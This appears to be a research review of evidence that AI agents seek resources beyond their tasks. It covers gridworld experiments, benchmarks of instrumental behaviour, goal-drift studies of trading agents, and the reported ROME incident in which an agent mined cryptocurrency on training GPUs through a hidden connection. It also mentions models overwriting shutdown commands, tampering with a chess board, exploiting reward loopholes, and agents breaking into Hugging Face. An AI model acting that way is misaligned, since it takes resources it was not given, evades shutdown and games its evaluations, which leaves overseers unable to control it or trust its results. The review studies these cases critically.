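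The preference for shape that Brown and Young found is also an average, and the weights in their fitted model varied a lot between individual features. The cross had a weight of 8.9, and the ring and the plus sign about 6.1 each. Blue and red had weights of 4.8 and 4.5, compared with 3.5 for the diamond. Under this model, an agent trained on a red diamond would value red more than the diamond shape. Black had the lowest weight among the features of the training goals, 1.6, which lowered the average for colour. This was probably because the maze walls were also black, so the colour did little to identify the goal.

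The two studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to. A thin diagonal line could have been a weak shape, like the diamond, while yellow stood out. The experiments also differed in network design, training length and the appearance of the objects, and nobody has varied these one at a time to find out which matters most.

Small details of how the goal looked on the screen changed what these agents pursued. It is therefore risky to use such games to predict whether a language model would learn to value resources. A language model receives information about money and computing power mainly as words and numbers, and it already associates those words with many other things.

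### From small games to broad training

The games support the third step of Ngo and colleagues' argument, that training on a wider range of situations removes many accidental correlations. But the training has to vary the right feature. The experimenters knew which one to change because they had created the correlation themselves, while developers of a general-purpose system would have to guess. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay the same throughout any training period, such as the absence of a major world war or the low price of clean water in rich countries. A system could come to depend on any of them, and developers could not include training examples for every way the world might change.

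Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice. They suggest that researchers change many fixed features one at a time and measure what fraction of the changes lead to the wrong goal. They also want to know how the problem changes as models become larger.

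Another limitation is that each game contains only one kind of task. Adding new mazes teaches an agent to find cheese in more places, but finding cheese is still its only task. A system trained on many real tasks has to work out what each one requires, usually from written instructions. Many simple proxies would fail there, since no single location or colour would lead to reward on all the tasks. Training on many tasks could favour the intended goal of following the instructions, or it could favour a goal based on something the tasks have in common, like the colour red in Brown and Young's mazes. None of these experiments trained agents on enough different tasks to show which effect would be stronger.

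Resources are also harder to separate from reward than a coin is from the end of a level. An experimenter can move the coin and leave the rest of the game unchanged. But many tasks can't be done without money, tools or computing time, so developers can't remove the correlation by training on resource-free versions of them. They would have to use tasks where an agent can gather more resources than it needs, and where doing so reduces its reward enough to matter.

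## Experiments in which agents kept collecting what they no longer needed

A key helps to produce the reward, unlike the end of a CoinRun level. Several experiments have tested agents with items like keys, which stop being useful once the agent has enough of them. These experiments are the closest small-scale parallels to the argument about resources.

### Keys that open nothing

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) adapted Keys and Chests from Heist, a maze game in the Procgen collection, following a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. They describe the game in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of Langosco and colleagues' paper. When the agent reaches a key, the key moves to the agent's inventory, which the game draws in the top right corner of the screen. The key stays there until the agent uses it to open a chest. The agent receives reward only for opening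 chests.

In training, chests outnumbered keys, so the agent could never have too many keys. In the test mazes, half the keys were useless, but the agent still gathered them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach keys it already had, which were shown in the inventory display, instead of opening the remaining chests.

Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They do not report how often agents gathered every key or tried to reach the display. For this game, they report only curves of the average return during training. The return was much lower in mazes with many keys than in mazes with many chests. Part of that gap may have arisen because chests were relatively scarce in the test mazes, so even an agent with the right goal might have taken longer to reach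 them.

Collecting useless keys delayed the agent, but the penalty was mild. The training method discounted rewards by 0.1% per step of delay, so reaching a chest 50 steps late reduced its value by only about 5%. A long detour could reduce the total reward more by using up the time left in the episode.

The simplified version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* allows a clearer test of whether agents collected surplus keys. Its ordinary training mazes had three keys and ten chests, and its test mazes had ten keys and three chests. Carrying two or three keys at once can save return trips, but a fourth key is useless when there are only three chests. The researchers therefore measured how many keys agents carried on average. Agents carried more under the training conditions in which they earned less from chests, which suggests that they were pursuing keys and not just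 getting lost.

The researchers suggest modelling the proxy goal as one that values both keys and chests. Suppose an agent values each key it collects and each chest it opens at 0.5. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, it can get at most 3, by collecting all the keys and opening three chests, which the reward also favours. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, collecting three keys and opening all the chests again gives 3, but collecting the other seven keys as well raises the total to 6.5. In this version, the episode ends when the agent has opened as many chests as the keys allow, so an agent with these values would collect every key before opening the last chest.

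### Shields after the monsters have gone

In Keys and Chests, the experimenters created the surplus by changing the mazes, but in Monster Gridworld, a game built by Shah and colleagues, the agent creates it by destroying the monsters that make shields useful. The agent starts on a 14-by-14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It earns 1 for eating an apple and loses 1 for meeting a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the meeting destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can carry up to ten shields. Monsters are faster than the agent because they sometimes move twice in a turn. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

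The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on the shortest episodes had little experience of a grid without them. In the longer test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left them with fewer apples. Agents trained on 100 or 200 steps behaved almost identically. Once the monsters were gone, these agents picked up shields at roughly the same rate as an agent moving at random.

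This result is easier to interpret than the one from Keys and Chests because the experiment included a random agent for comparison. Any agent crossing the grid will walk over some shields by accident, but the agents trained on short episodes collected more than they would have by accident. The result also does not depend on one unusual agent, because for each episode length Shah and colleagues trained ten agents, set aside the best and the worst, and tested each of the other eight on 100 episodes.

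These agents did not ignore apples altogether. Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that would all have done well in the short episodes, from preferring shields only when monsters are present to always preferring them, and the agents' behaviour fell somewhere in the middle. Their training had included some evidence for the intended goal, because they received a reward for each apple they ate and none for picking up shields.

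Once no monsters are left, extra shields have no use, and fetching them takes time the agent could spend collecting apples. The agents kept collecting shields anyway. However, an agent with little experience of a grid without monsters might act as if monsters could return, in which case keeping some spare shields would be sensible.

An agent trained to raise money could have the same problem. If it were good enough at the task, it would create a surplus, which was rare in its training.

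### Trees felled faster than they grew

Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, differs from both games because the thing the agent harvests is itself rewarded. The agent earns 1 for each tree it fells on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. When there are fewer than ten, the chance that a new one appears at each step depends on the number still standing, $n$:

$$r = \max\!\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 11}\right).$$

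| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait in steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 28.8% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 22.4% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 8.7% | 11.5 |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

An agent that leaves most of the trees standing can therefore fell far more over time than one that clears the grid.

In this experiment, the agent learned continually as it acted on 256 copies of the grid. Nobody reset the grids, and there was no separate test. At first the agent moved at random and rarely cut down a tree. As it became better at cutting them down, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. It still went for trees when only one to three were left, and soon most of the grids had none.

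The agent then got almost no reward for a long period, until it learned to leave the last few trees alone and both the trees and the reward recovered. By the end, it readily felled trees only when at least seven were standing, and the grids usually held between six and nine. Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the training with other random seeds.

The surplus test does not fit this case. The agent never had more trees than it could use, and felling them was never just a means, since even the last tree earned its full reward. Its mistake was to take immediate rewards and lose larger ones later. A critic could call this a lack of foresight, and so a failure of capability. Shah and colleagues count it as goal misgeneralisation because the behaviour fitted the goal of felling trees as fast as possible, and training always favoured felling faster while the agent was too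 clumsy to threaten the supply. Either way, the result is weak evidence that a means can become an end.

The experiment is more useful as evidence about whether continued training corrects a bad goal. Ngo and colleagues assume for simplicity that training stops before a system is deployed. Here training continued and did remove the bad goal, but only after the damage was done. The reward was at a peak shortly before the collapse, so developers who watched only the reward would have seen a steadily improving agent.

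Correction also depended on the trees growing back. In other runs, the researchers set the minimum chance of a new tree appearing to zero. The agent again felled every tree, and no more grew. From then on, every policy earned zero reward, so further training could not correct the agent. Continued training would correct a system that hoarded money or computing power only if hoarding lowered its reward and the system could still earn more afterwards by behaving differently.

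### Needless questions and a key without a door

Information can be a resource too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$. Each expression had two unknowns, and in each example the computer asked the user for both values before answering. On new expressions with one or three unknowns, Gopher generally asked the right number of questions. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a question first. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked for the value of 6.

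Gopher adjusted the number of questions to suit most expressions, so it was not just repeating a script with two questions. But every example in its prompt had called for questions, so none showed that it could answer without asking any. Gopher learned to ask questions from these examples, without any reward, so the result shows only that the same kind of mistake can occur outside reinforcement learning.

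In a more recent test, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language-model agent in small grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached its goal every time. Another grid had two equally short paths, one of which contained a key the agent did not need. The researchers conclude that such useless objects systematically influence the agent. They conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the task in the prompt.

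The unnecessary key lay on one of the shortest paths to the goal, so the agent could pass it without taking extra steps. A preference for that path is weaker evidence than a detour would be, because an agent that pursues only the goal has no reason to avoid the key.

### Other explanations for the surplus

A faulty reward can also make an agent persist in behaviour that falls short of its goal. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent in the video game Private Eye that moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. The agent was maximising a learned reward function that gave credit for this movement, although the game itself did not. A faulty reward does not explain the behaviour in Keys and Chests or Monster Gridworld, because their rewards never gave credit for keys or shields.

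Visual attraction to keys might explain part of the agent's behavior in the original Keys and Chests. The agent's network had no memory and saw one frame at a time, so the inventory display was its only record of the keys it held. The network may have responded to the picture of a key wherever it appeared, which would explain why the agent chased the display. A goal of having keys explains this less well, because the agent already had the keys shown there. However, the simplified version presents keys in the maze and keys in the inventory as separate layers of input, and agents still carried more keys than they could use. Monster Gridworld gives the agent its stock of shields as a number. Confusion with the display therefore cannot account for the surplus in either game.

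The agents may instead have had a simple habit of approaching any key or shield in view, which is hard to rule out. The agents in Monster Gridworld still went for some apples, so their preference for shields was not absolute, but a habit can also vary in strength with the situation. An unfamiliar way to obtain keys or shields could have shown whether the agents planned, but none of these games offered one.

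The third possibility is that the agents learned to act as if the shortage in training would continue. Someone who has lived through food shortages may fill a cupboard with tins because they expect the shops to run out, not because they like owning tins. Taking all the keys was the right choice in every ordinary training maze. The simplified game shows the agent every key and chest, so it could in principle have noticed that it had enough keys. But when keys are always scarce in training, a network doesn't need to learn to compare the number of keys with the number of chests.

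*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* provides some support for this reading. Agents trained only on mazes with plenty of keys did less well when keys were scarce, whereas agents trained on any other mixture of mazes did well there. This could mean that agents learn a routine suited to the supply they are used to. But the researchers do not report what these agents did wrong, so they may just have lacked practice with scarce keys.

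The behavioural definitions of goal misgeneralisation apply whether the agents valued keys, approached them by habit or expected to need them. The reason they collected keys does matter for Ngo and colleagues' argument, because a more capable agent would probably correct a mistaken expectation once it understood its situation, but would have no such reason to stop valuing resources for their own sake.

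Researchers could separate these explanations by putting an agent in a maze with keys and no chests. An agent that collected keys only to open chests should stop collecting them, while one that valued keys or approached them by habit should continue. None of these papers reports such a test with keys. The closest is Monster Gridworld after the last monster has gone, which makes it the stronger of the two main examples.

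### Varying how often the resource is needed

More varied training largely corrected the behaviour in both games, although the agents still needed the resource. Agents trained on 100-step episodes needed shields at the start of each episode but stopped pursuing them when the monsters had gone. In the simplified Keys and Chests, standard training worked once about one maze in ten had plenty of keys, and the agent needed keys to open the chests even in those mazes.

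Every episode of these games required the resource, yet agents learned to stop gathering it as long as training also included enough situations in which more of it was useless. This counts against one reading of Ngo and colleagues' suggestion that the goal of acquiring resources could survive broad training because so many tasks require them. If the result holds more widely, how often a system has a surplus in training, and how much reward it loses by adding to it, matter more than how many tasks call for resources.

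In these games, the agent could easily learn when it no longer needed to collect more, because it could see that the monsters had gone or that keys outnumbered chests. It is often much harder to tell whether a company has enough money or a research project has enough computing time.

These experiments also varied only some of the factors in the argument. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varied how often keys were scarce, but not how often the agent needed them. Shah and colleagues used three episode lengths, which changed how much of the training called for shields, but always within the same game. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained agents on many different tasks while varying the share of those tasks that require a resource.

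Researchers could begin such an experiment with a range of tasks that all require keys, then replace more and more of them with tasks in which keys are useless. After each change, they would offer the agents spare keys for a small penalty, in both familiar and new tasks. We cannot tell from the existing games whether agents would come to value resources in general after using them for many different purposes.

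## Tests of language models for resource-seeking

Unlike the maze agents, a language model learns from a vast amount of human text before it receives any reward. In this stage, called pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word. Much of the text is about people who want money and power, and some is about machines that want them too. Developers then usually train the model further with examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning.

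A language model that gathers resources its task doesn't call for could be doing so for at least three reasons. The model may be imitating characters in its training text. Reward may have reinforced gathering, as Ngo and colleagues suggest. Or the model may have worked out that the resources would help with the goal in its prompt. Only the second reason would support the resource argument. Comparing finished models rarely reveals which reason applies, because developers change the training text, rewards and models' abilities together. Experiments that change one part of training and keep the rest fixed are more informative.

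### Imitation of text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how training text affects language models by training several from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as the computer HAL 9000. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well when the stakes were high.

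They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. The bad option always offered something useful for many goals, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose it. The invented documents covered the situations in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

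| Text about AI in pretraining | First group | Second group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

None of these models had yet received any reward, so the differences between them came from the text alone. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so the 45% is less alarming than it looks. The differences between the models matter more, and they partly persisted after later training on good answers and preferences. After that training, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read good examples chose badly 9% of the time on the first group, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model that had read extra bad examples also chose better than the ordinary one.

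The models only stated these choices and had no opportunity to act on them. The rates also combine results on resources with those on deception, shutdown and other topics. The filter removed text about AI but not text about people seeking wealth or status, so the experiment can't show how much models learn from text about human ambition. It does show that a finished model's answers about power may partly reflect the text it was trained on, whatever its rewards were.

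### Benchmarks for instrumental behaviour

He et al. (2025) created the benchmark InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. None of the categories is resource acquisition. A second language model judges whether each response shows the behaviour being tested.

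The critique *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) notes that experimenters often measure power-seeking by whether a model eludes human control or wins by illegitimate means. In its examples, models overwrote a command to shut themselves down, or altered a chess board to beat a stronger program. A model could do either without seeking money or computing power, so such results are only indirect evidence of resource-seeking.

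The wording of a prompt can also change the score substantially. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran the benchmark on several versions of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. Each prompt ended with a short instruction that either encouraged the model to avoid disruption and keep control of the resources it needed to finish, or told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. In a 30-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions, the judge found instrumental behaviour in 81.7% of responses with the first instruction and 2.8% with the second. With the second, another 20% of responses were refusals on safety grounds.

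The base version of the same model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, scored 60% and 25%. Pretraining alone can therefore produce such responses, which again suggests imitation. Later training mainly made the model more responsive to either instruction. Hoscilowicz compared only these two instructions, so the figures do not show how the models behave when the prompt contains neither.

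In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, which its developers had saved at different stages of training and released. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer, for example to a maths or coding problem. The table shows five of the copies, with the rate from the main judge and how often a second judge agreed with the main judge.

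| Stage of training | Responses judged instrumental | Agreement between judges |
|---|---:|---:|
| After examples of good answers | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, final | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Between the first and last rows, the model stopped showing instrumental behaviour in 13 scenarios and started showing it in three. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested that model only at the start and end of training. The peak at step 200 is less certain than the final fall, because the two judges agreed on little more than half of the responses at that step.

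These results count against the idea that more reinforcement learning always brings more instrumental behaviour. They are weaker evidence about resource-seeking, partly because the benchmark leaves it out. Alparslan and colleagues also note that rewards for solving maths problems offer little direct incentive to acquire resources, whereas Ngo and colleagues' argument concerns tasks that require them. In addition, Alparslan and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. If later training lengthened the model's reasoning, the judge may have seen less of what the model finally proposed to do.

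The study also had no comparison run with different rewards, so it links the rise and fall to stages of training without showing what caused them. Like the other two tests, it scored what models wrote rather than what they did.

### Resources taken in a simulated job

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested models' actions by putting seven finished models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and giving them ordinary maintenance work, such as setting up a user account with limited access. Each run consisted of ten tasks in one long conversation, and the study covered 2,800 tasks in all. The researchers used a definition of power-seeking from Pan and colleagues (2023) that includes acquiring resources beyond what the task needs. This is close to the surplus test from the small games, because both allow an agent to take what the job requires.

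A language model judged the logs, counting hoarding, network scanning and unnecessary data collection as resource acquisition. Human reviewers upheld 40 of the 51 cases it flagged as power-seeking, and the researchers lowered the overall rates accordingly. The resource figures in the table do not include this correction.

| Model | Resource acquisition, uncorrected | All power-seeking, corrected |
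|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.3% | 5.56% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.7% | 0.28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 1.54% |
| Grok 4 | 0.1% | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.0% | 0.00% |

Resource acquisition averaged 0.87%. GPT-5 mini scored highest on it but nearly lowest on power-seeking overall, so the resource score probably includes actions not counted in the overall judgement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high overall rate may also be misleading. The model could see a list of upcoming tasks and often started on them before anyone assigned them, guessing the instructions from the task names. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination, meaning it made up requirements and acted on them.

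In some runs, the prompt warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. This threat would have given a model that planned to protect itself more reason to seek power, but there is no sign that it increased power-seeking. The uncorrected rate of power-seeking was 1.0% with the threat alone and 2.0% without it. When the prompt warned that reviewers would look for shortcuts, the rate was 2.14% with or without the threat. There were too few cases for differences of this size to mean much.

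Task difficulty mattered more. Models showed power-seeking 8.7% of the time on tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% on tasks that took five or fewer. A struggling model might seek more access because it expects the access to help, which would be planning, but it also has more turns in which to overstep by accident.

To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and expand its role. The judge flagged all 40 runs, but the model averaged only 7.4% on the scale used for the resource figures above. Low scores on that scale are therefore better compared with 7.4% than with 100%, and GPT-5 mini's 3.7% is half the score of a model told to seek power.

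The models wrote down their thoughts with each command, which allows a rough comparison between what they wrote and what they did. When threatened with termination, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that it wanted to raise its pass rate above 70%, then went back to repair tasks it had failed. GPT-5.2 sometimes used administrator rights without mentioning them. Written thoughts can reveal a model's motive, but the lack of a stated motive is not evidence that the model had none.

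*SysAdmin* tested finished models, so it can't show what produced the few cases it found. The low rates suggest that these models had no strong general tendency to gather resources in routine work. The researchers caution that tasks of at most 25 turns may be too short for gathering resources to be useful. They also tuned the judge to ignore unneeded administrator access where using it was standard practice.

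Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a newer model than those in the table, reports no new concerning alignment properties. This is a general assessment of the model's alignment, not a measured rate of unrequested resource acquisition.

### Profit pursued first as a means

An agent that kept pursuing profit after it had served its purpose would seem to be treating profit as a goal in itself. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) looked for early signs of this in a simulated stock market. A language model managed a fund, and its prompt set the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. As a step towards that goal, the model first had to maximise profit until the fund's assets passed a set value. It then had to reverse its strategy, because no group of shares served both goals.

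The researchers measured two kinds of drift over the next ten trading quarters. The first was buying fewer low-emission shares than in a run with no profit phase. An agent that put 80% of its budget into these shares in that run, but only 60% after a profit phase, would score 0.2. The second was failing to sell the profitable shares the agent already held.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, even when the profit phase lasted 64 quarters. But it kept many of its old shares in the hardest condition, where emails and news stories also urged it to pursue profit. The other three models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted more as the profit phase grew longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models failed to sell old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

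The models' stated goals generally matched their trades. When the researchers asked each agent at the end what goal it was following, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always gave the assigned one. The models that drifted more were also more likely to name a different goal, usually a mixture of profit and emissions unless outside messages had pushed for profit.

Further tests suggest that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, rather than that money had become a final goal. When Arike and colleagues erased the conversation history but left the portfolio as it was, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless text, the models that had drifted most tended to be the most disrupted. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.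 Whatever the explanation, training had not changed the models, and a preference that depends on the conversation history is very different from a goal that training has built into a network's parameters.

The results also do not support the idea that these models favour profit. In a separate test without a profit phase, agents received emails and news stories meant to make them abandon their assigned goal. With a brief prompt, agents assigned to maximise profit drifted towards cutting emissions by 0.51 to 0.93, while agents assigned to cut emissions drifted towards profit by 0.25 to 0.37. This comparison is rough because the messages may not have been equally persuasive in both directions.

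In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but swapped the goals, making emissions cuts the temporary means and profit the final goal. Their results are therefore evidence about whether models can keep pursuing a means after it has served its purpose, but not about whether they do so when the means is money.

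All the newer models resisted outside pressure almost perfectly for 30 quarters, but they were worse at switching goals. After 32 quarters of cutting emissions, they generally identified profit as the new goal, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B did not fully adjust their portfolios. When newer models took over a run that GPT-4o mini had started, most of them invested new money for profit but kept the old low-emission shares. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered from the longer of these runs.

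Here the models could state the right goal and still fail to act on it fully. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agents to use the whole budget, including shares they already held. But holding on to old shares could easily be inertia or poor execution. In a related test, GPT-5 mini drifted much less when the prompt stated that requirement explicitly, so some apparent drift may have come from unclear instructions.

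### A habit that accompanies good answers

The resource argument is about training, which neither trading study varied. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee varied it in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). They prepared a language model whose better answers tended to show an irrelevant habit that its worse answers lacked. Another language model ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Human raters in a survey had similar preferences.

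In the main experiment, the habit was using the word "AI". Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. Yet when two answers were otherwise similar, the ranking model ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time. The word spread because it appeared alongside other features that made answers better, much as Ngo and colleagues predict in their first step.

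The researchers also tried nine other habits, including one they called resource acquisition, though that name suggests more than they measured. They counted any answer that requested information or resources, so a request for more data would qualify. Asking for data is often sensible, and it lets the user decide whether to provide it.

They tested these nine habits with a method called best-of-N sampling, which does not change the model's parameters. The model writes several answers, and a program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose one answer in five has a habit, and those answers always outscore the rest. With 16 answers, the program would keep one without the habit only if all 16 lacked it, which has a probability of $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%. Real habits are less closely tied to high scores. The share of selected answers containing the word "AI" rose from 20% to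 60% as the number of candidates went from one to 16. All nine habits, including requests for resources, also became more common.

Reward misspecification explains part of this effect. The reward model had learned to favour the word "AI", preferring the answer that contained it in 77% of pairs with otherwise similar content. But the word also became more common when Hahm and colleagues used independent reward models without that bias, because the better answers still contained it. That result is closer to the resource argument, in which a correct reward reinforces something it does not directly reward. When the researchers made answers with and without the habit about equally good, the habit no longer spread.

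This experiment is the clearest evidence from language models that training can reinforce whatever accompanies a good result. But the researchers created the link between the habit and quality themselves, so the experiment can't show how often gathering resources accompanies success in ordinary training. A habit of asking for data also isn't the same as a goal, because the model could learn to ask without planning to obtain the data or having any use for it.

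In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models in four games with loopholes in their scoring or evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, sometimes while their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. The exploits carried over to other settings only in limited ways. These games had faulty rewards and did not measure resource-seeking. Still, if habits of gathering resources spread in a similarly limited way, a model that learned to ask for more data would not necessarily start taking money or computing time without permission.

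## Resource-taking observed in real training runs and use

A few AI agents have taken resources when nobody was testing for that behaviour. These incidents are more realistic than controlled tests of language models, in which researchers choose the situation and watch for a particular behaviour. However, the records are usually incomplete, and nobody varied the conditions to find out what made the agents act as they did.

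### Computing power diverted to cryptocurrency

ROME is a language-model agent for coding tasks, built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers posted their paper on it at the end of December 2025. In a short passage on safety, they write that Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from their training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital money.

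The developers first suspected a misconfigured firewall or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, so they compared the alert times with their reinforcement learning records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and its logs showed that it had started the steps that led to the traffic. According to the developers, the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The prompts contained no instruction to do either, and the tasks did not require it.

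The developers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous because an instrumental action serves a goal, while a side effect is unplanned. The developers do not explain what the mining was supposed to achieve.

The passage attracted little attention until March 2026, when the founder of an AI company quoted it on social media. Journalists then added their own explanations, none of which the developers' account establishes. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) says the agent "apparently decided on its own" that more computing power and money would help with its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presents mining as a way to get a high score, but adds that the trigger is unclear and may lie in the training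 data. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* suggests that reinforcement learning encouraged the agent to explore. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links the incident to convergent instrumental goals.

The many reports of the incident do not independently confirm it, since they all go back to the same passage. The OECD's incident database entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of press reports. When The Block's article and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* appeared, the developers had not replied to either outlet, and they do not seem to have published a fuller account since.

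They have not released transcripts of the episodes or reported how many involved mining. They also do not report which tasks the agent was working on, whether the mining made money, or whose account would have received it. Most importantly for the resource argument, they do not report whether episodes with mining earned more reward than others.

### Whether the agent chose to mine

A commenter on a forum thread, *sfv's Shortform*, suggests that the agent may have installed a malicious software package, which let an outside attacker do the mining. The commenter argues that the hidden connection would have been almost useless to an agent already working inside Alibaba's cloud but very useful to an attacker. The developers' logs do not clearly rule this out, because installing a malicious package would also be a step that the agent started and that led to the suspicious traffic. Knowing who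 owned the account for the mining proceeds would help settle the question.

There is also some doubt about which model did the mining, and if it was not ROME, ROME's rewards cannot explain the behaviour. The passage appears in the part of the paper on preparing training data, where the developers describe using other models to produce examples for ROME. However, they attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning and matched it to records from that stage, which suggests that ROME was responsible.

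If ROME did start the mining itself, there are four main explanations, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Learned final goal | The agent takes money or computing power on unrelated tasks, even when neither can help |
| Plan for the task | Its reasoning connects the money to the task, or it tries to spend the money on the task |
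| Exploitation of a faulty reward | Mining raises the reward without improving the work |
| Random exploration | Mining is rare, unrelated to the task and no more common after further training |

A learned final goal could explain why the violations recurred. But the violations were of several kinds, and the developers do not report how many involved mining or whether mining occurred on more than one task. Mining also uses up computing power to earn money, and a general desire for resources would not by itself explain trading one for the other.

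The agent might instead have planned to use the money for its task. Another commenter on the thread imagines an agent, told to cut a town's electricity costs, that mines cryptocurrency to pay someone to switch off lights in government buildings. ROME's tasks did not require mining, but that is only weak evidence against such a plan, because an agent can be wrong about what would help. This explanation also lacks support, because no published record shows the agent reasoning about such a plan or spending the money.

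The rewards could also have been faulty. Elsewhere in their paper, the developers warn that badly written tests can reward flawed code and teach an agent to exploit the tests. They built a four-stage filter to remove such cases from the training data. But a test of whether code works would not normally reward mining, and the developers report none that did.

A comparison of success rates would show whether reward encouraged mining at all. Suppose that 60% of all episodes succeed. With this average as the baseline, a success counts as +0.4 and a failure as −0.6. If episodes with mining also succeed 60% of the time, the average push towards mining is

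$$0.6(0.4)-0.4(0.6)=0.$$

If they succeed 70% of the time, the push is +0.1. A positive push would not show that mining caused the extra successes, since the agent might mine more often on easy tasks. A push of zero would be evidence against the idea that reward taught the agent to mine, though mining could still have grown out of a broader habit, such as fetching extra tools, that improved its success on other tasks.

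Random exploration could explain the mining, even though mining takes several correct steps, because a language model samples from actions that its earlier training has made plausible, and its training data may have included a great deal about mining. Exploration explains an isolated episode better than repeated ones, so the missing episode count matters here too. Of the four explanations, a learned final goal has the least support, because it predicts a pattern across tasks, and the developers do not describe one. Their account has too little detail to rank the other three.

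### Agents that broke in to study their test

The evidence about motive is much better for an intrusion in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

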